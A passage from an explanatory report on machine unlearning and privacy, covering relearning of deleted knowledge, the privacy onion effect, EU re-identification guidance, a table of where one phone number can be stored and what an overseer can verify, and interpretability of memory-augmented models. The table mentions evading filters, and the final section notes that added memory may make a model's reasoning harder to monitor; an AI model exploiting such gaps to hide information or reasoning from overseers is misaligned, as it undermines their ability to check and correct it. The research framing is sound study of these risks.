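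Training on unrelated data restored deleted knowledge in the networks that *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined, but not in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026). In the second study, one to three training steps on the secret itself restored it. Anyone who can train on a secret already has it, so the more worrying result for privacy is that a probe still detected the memorized secret in the edited model's activations.

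Longer training can turn suppression into something closer to real deletion. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studied networks that first learned an artificial grammar and were then fine-tuned on data without some of its rules. At first, the networks could relearn most kinds of deleted rule much faster than a new network could learn them, but this advantage disappeared after long enough fine-tuning.

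### The privacy onion effect

Another approach is to find the training examples at greatest risk, remove them and train again. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, tried this on the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. They trained 200,000 models on random subsets to find the 5,000 images most vulnerable to membership inference. When set to wrongly flag one non-member in 10,000, the attack identified 1.5% of all the training images but only 0.1% of the other 45,000. After they retrained without the 5,000, it identified 0.6% of those 45,000.

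Removing the most exposed images exposed others that had been safe. The researchers suspect that ordinary examples become outliers once the more extreme ones are gone. Under the long-tail argument, an image may become a one-off when the few images like it are removed. The effect persisted when the researchers replaced the removed images with 5,000 randomly labelled images from another collection, so freed capacity was not the cause.

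Language models show similar effects. *Second-Order Information Matters* (2024) found that deleting the most exposed samples made some safe ones more exposed, while deleting random samples made no significant difference. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing some people's personal data can lead a model to memorize other people's.

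Deleting data from a finished model can also put others at risk. Both *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) and *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that several deletion methods made membership inference easier on the data that was kept. One likely reason is that many of these methods train the model further on that data.

A company that deletes one customer's data on request may therefore expose another customer, and it would have to repeat its privacy tests after each deletion to find out. This could become a legal problem in Europe. According to Brännvall and colleagues, draft guidelines that the European Data Protection Board adopted in July 2026 cover AI models and require the risk of re-identification to be insignificant for every individual, so lowering the average risk would not be enough. Differential privacy avoids the problem because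 its guarantee covers every record in any dataset.

### One phone number in seven places

The table follows one customer's phone number through the options.

| Where the number is | Who could still get it | What an overseer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | Anyone who can extract it | Whether known attacks succeed |
| Weights behind a filter | Anyone who evades the filter or copies the weights | Only the filter, without direct access to the model |
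| Weights edited after training | Possibly anyone who trains the model further | Whether more training brings it back |
| Learned memory | Anyone who can extract it from the parts they can use | Which rows or blocks the model used |
| Readable database | Anyone with permission, a working attack or a copy | The entry and when the model fetched it |
| Prompt | Anyone who sees the conversation or its logs | The text that the model received |
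| Nowhere | Nobody, though removing it may expose someone else's | That the model cannot supply it |

Moving the number to a database or a prompt helps an overseer, who can change or delete it and see whether the answer changes. If the assistant still gives the old number after it is deleted, the weights must hold a copy. An overseer can't run this test on a filter, and a shallow edit can pass a simple test while the information remains. Learned memory is in between, because an overseer can switch off a block and measure the effect but can't read what the block held.

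The choice also depends on whether the system needs the number. A courier service needs it, so a database with access controls is a sensible place to keep it. If a model only diagnoses router faults, the provider should remove the number before training.

### Whether the remaining network is easier to interpret

None of these studies tests whether a network becomes easier to interpret once its facts are stored elsewhere. The Engram researchers came closest when they found that the activations in layer 5 of their model most resembled those around layer 12 of a comparable model without the table. They conclude that, with the table, the early layers no longer need to assemble familiar names and phrases. Google DeepMind's team failed to explain how early layers recognize athletes' names, so a table might take over some of the work that is hardest to interpret.

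The layers that an added memory frees may do other work that is just as hard to follow. Compared with a model of the same total size, Engram scored 5.0 points higher on a set of difficult reasoning tasks but only 1.9 points higher on trivia. It also predicted text slightly better, and models that predict text better tend to do more reasoning without writing it out. An added memory could therefore make a model's reasoning harder to monitor even if it makes the stored facts easier to isolate.

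Co-LMLM would allow a more direct test. Yair Feldman and colleagues have released their code, data and models, and they compared each model with an ordinary one of the same size trained on the same text. Researchers could compare the circuits that the two kinds of model use for a task that requires no stored facts, such as closing a quotation. If the circuits were about the same size when the models performed equally well, memorized facts would probably not be what makes that task hard to trace.
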